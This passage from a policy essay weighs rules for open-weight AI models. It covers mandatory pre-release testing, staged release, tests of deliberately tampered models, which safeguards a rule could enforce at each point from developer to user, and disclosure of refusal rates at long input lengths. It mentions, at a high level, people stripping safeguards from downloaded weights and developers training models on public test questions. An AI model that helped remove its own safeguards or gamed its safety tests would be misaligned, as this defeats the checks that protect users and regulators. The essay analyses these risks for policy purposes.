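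Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. His main concern is that an authoritarian government could gain military superiority through AI, which applies whether or not the weights are public.

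Amodei disagreed with the signatories about who gains from wide access. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years, even if the defenders had the same model. This is his best reply to the letter, because the letter's strongest examples come from cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find and repair a flaw within hours. The question remains open because nobody has shown that a current open-weight model gives a novice that much help, and Amodei wants tests to answer it.

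The signatories' best reply is that mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open releases. Amodei's post doesn't specify what would happen to a model that failed. A closed model that failed could still be released with stronger filters and account checks, but an open-weight developer can't rely on either, so failure might mean keeping the weights private. A regulator could then block open releases near the frontier one at a time by setting a strict pass mark. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to work. If only American developers had to comply, dangerous weights could still come from elsewhere.

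Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft sells cloud computing. Their positions are closer than the accusations suggest, since both oppose a blanket ban on open weights and favor targeted measures against the theft of model capabilities. They disagree about whether a developer should have to produce evidence of safety before an irreversible release or whether the government should need evidence of harm before intervening.

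### The case for staged release and tests under modification

Casper and colleagues, who include researchers at Hugging Face and Britain's AI Security Institute, consider tests of tampered models necessary for judging the real risks of an open release. They also recommend staged deployment, in which developers give partial access before releasing the weights. Their paper covers technical research, not policy, but a law could require either measure without banning open weights.

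Staged release also has some value for defenders, apart from what the developer learns. If a forthcoming open-weight model has a new hacking ability, several weeks of limited access give defenders time to use it before the general release.

Supporters of rapid release can fairly object that a delay achieves little if the developer has already decided to publish. The two or three weeks that Z.ai and Mistral allowed are enough to fix a specific fault but not to retrain a large model from scratch. A staged release is more convincing if the developer announces beforehand which results would make it postpone or cancel the final stage. Publishing those limits with the results for the modified model would be the developer's best answer to critics of open weights.

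Developers can allow for later improvements in tampering by requiring models to score well below the danger level before release. They would have to guess how far below, though, and a large margin could hold back models that would never have caused harm.

### Where a rule could act

The following table shows which safeguards a rule could enforce at each point between a model's developer and its user.

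| Who must comply | Safeguards the rule could enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Data filtering, refusal training for short and long inputs, tampering tests, staged release | No control over copies afterwards |
| Cloud host | Guard models, account checks, logs, suspension of service | Misses people with their own hardware |
| Model-sharing platform | Tests and labels for uploads, identity checks, removal | Copies can move to other sites |
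| Deployer (the organisation offering a service based on the model) | System prompts, guard models, refusal tests after fine-tuning | Reaches mainly those willing to comply |
| User | Penalties for harmful use | Usually comes after the harm |

Only developers can leave knowledge out of the original weights, so the best time for a rule aimed at people determined to remove safeguards is before release. Rules at this stage can also cover refusal training, but that mostly benefits operators who keep it. A government can influence foreign developers that want to sell in its market, as the EU does, but it has little influence over a developer that stays out of that market and posts the weights online.

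Cloud hosts matter more as models grow, because most people who want to run the largest ones at full size have to rent the hardware. A host could check who its customers are and stop serving those it catches misusing a model. But to catch much misuse, it would have to inspect private inputs and outputs, which would take away the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to choose open weights. These measures would achieve little for a model with 8 billion parameters, because it can run on a home computer.

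Model-sharing platforms can make modified models harder to find. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so a platform does not take on the developer's duties just by hosting the files. A separate rule could require platforms to test uploads described as based on a model above a certain level of ability. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions limits on models trained for harmful purposes as an option, but warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public. Requiring identity checks before a download would harm researchers less than removing models.

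A rule for deployers is the most useful protection against accidents. It could require the hospital to repeat a refusal test each time it fine-tunes its model, and to add a guard model if the results get worse. It would do nothing about a person who runs a model alone for a harmful purpose. Amodei makes the same objection to a ban on Chinese models in American companies. Penalties for users apply to such a person in principle, but they do not enforce any safeguard in the model, and they depend on the police finding out.

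### Rules for long inputs

EU law treats a model's input length as a technical detail. An annex to the AI Act requires providers to tell companies building on their models the maximum input size, such as the context window. The Commission's guidelines list expected context length among the information a provider should include if it contests the systemic-risk label. Neither text requires the provider to show that refusals work at those lengths.

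The code of practice comes closer, because it requires elicitation methods to match the model's expected use. If a developer advertises a million-token window for agents and large document collections, inputs of that length are part of the expected use. But the code covers only models with systemic risk, and its elicitation rules concern finding dangerous capabilities. A developer could follow them by measuring how well the model performs long tasks, without reporting how often it refuses.

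The EU could add a disclosure rule under an existing duty. Developers already have to publish information about their model's capabilities and limitations to qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission could specify that this information includes the rates of harmful answers and wrongful refusals for short inputs, for inputs of 100,000 tokens and for inputs that fill the advertised context window. The rule would also cover smaller open models, which matters because Meta's small Llama models were harder to make safe than its large ones.

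A company that can train such a model would be able to afford the test. A thousand inputs of a million tokens each, half with harmful requests and half with harmless ones, total a billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32,000 times as many. Smaller groups that extend the context window of an existing model would find the test harder to afford, so the rule might let them test fewer inputs or advertise only the length they had tested.

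The design of the test would matter more than its price. If the rule let developers test with plainly harmful requests surrounded by random filler, many models would pass but still fail when the surrounding documents were related to the request or the harmful aim was unstated. Regulators would also need to keep some of the test questions private, since developers could otherwise train their models on them.

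Such a rule would most benefit operators who want to keep the safeguards, along with the people who use their services. An operator could compare models before choosing one, limit inputs to a length at which refusals still work, or pay for a guard model only where it needs one. Developers that invest in long-context safety training could point to a measured result. The rule would not hinder a person who intends to remove the safeguards, because it would improve and measure refusals that they plan to delete.

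The developer's figures would be less useful to the hospital after it fine-tuned its copy, because they would describe the model before those changes. The hospital would need access to the test so it could run it on its own copy. A rule that also required developers to publish a practice version of the test, with long inputs and a scoring method, would let operators do this, and regulators could still use the private questions.
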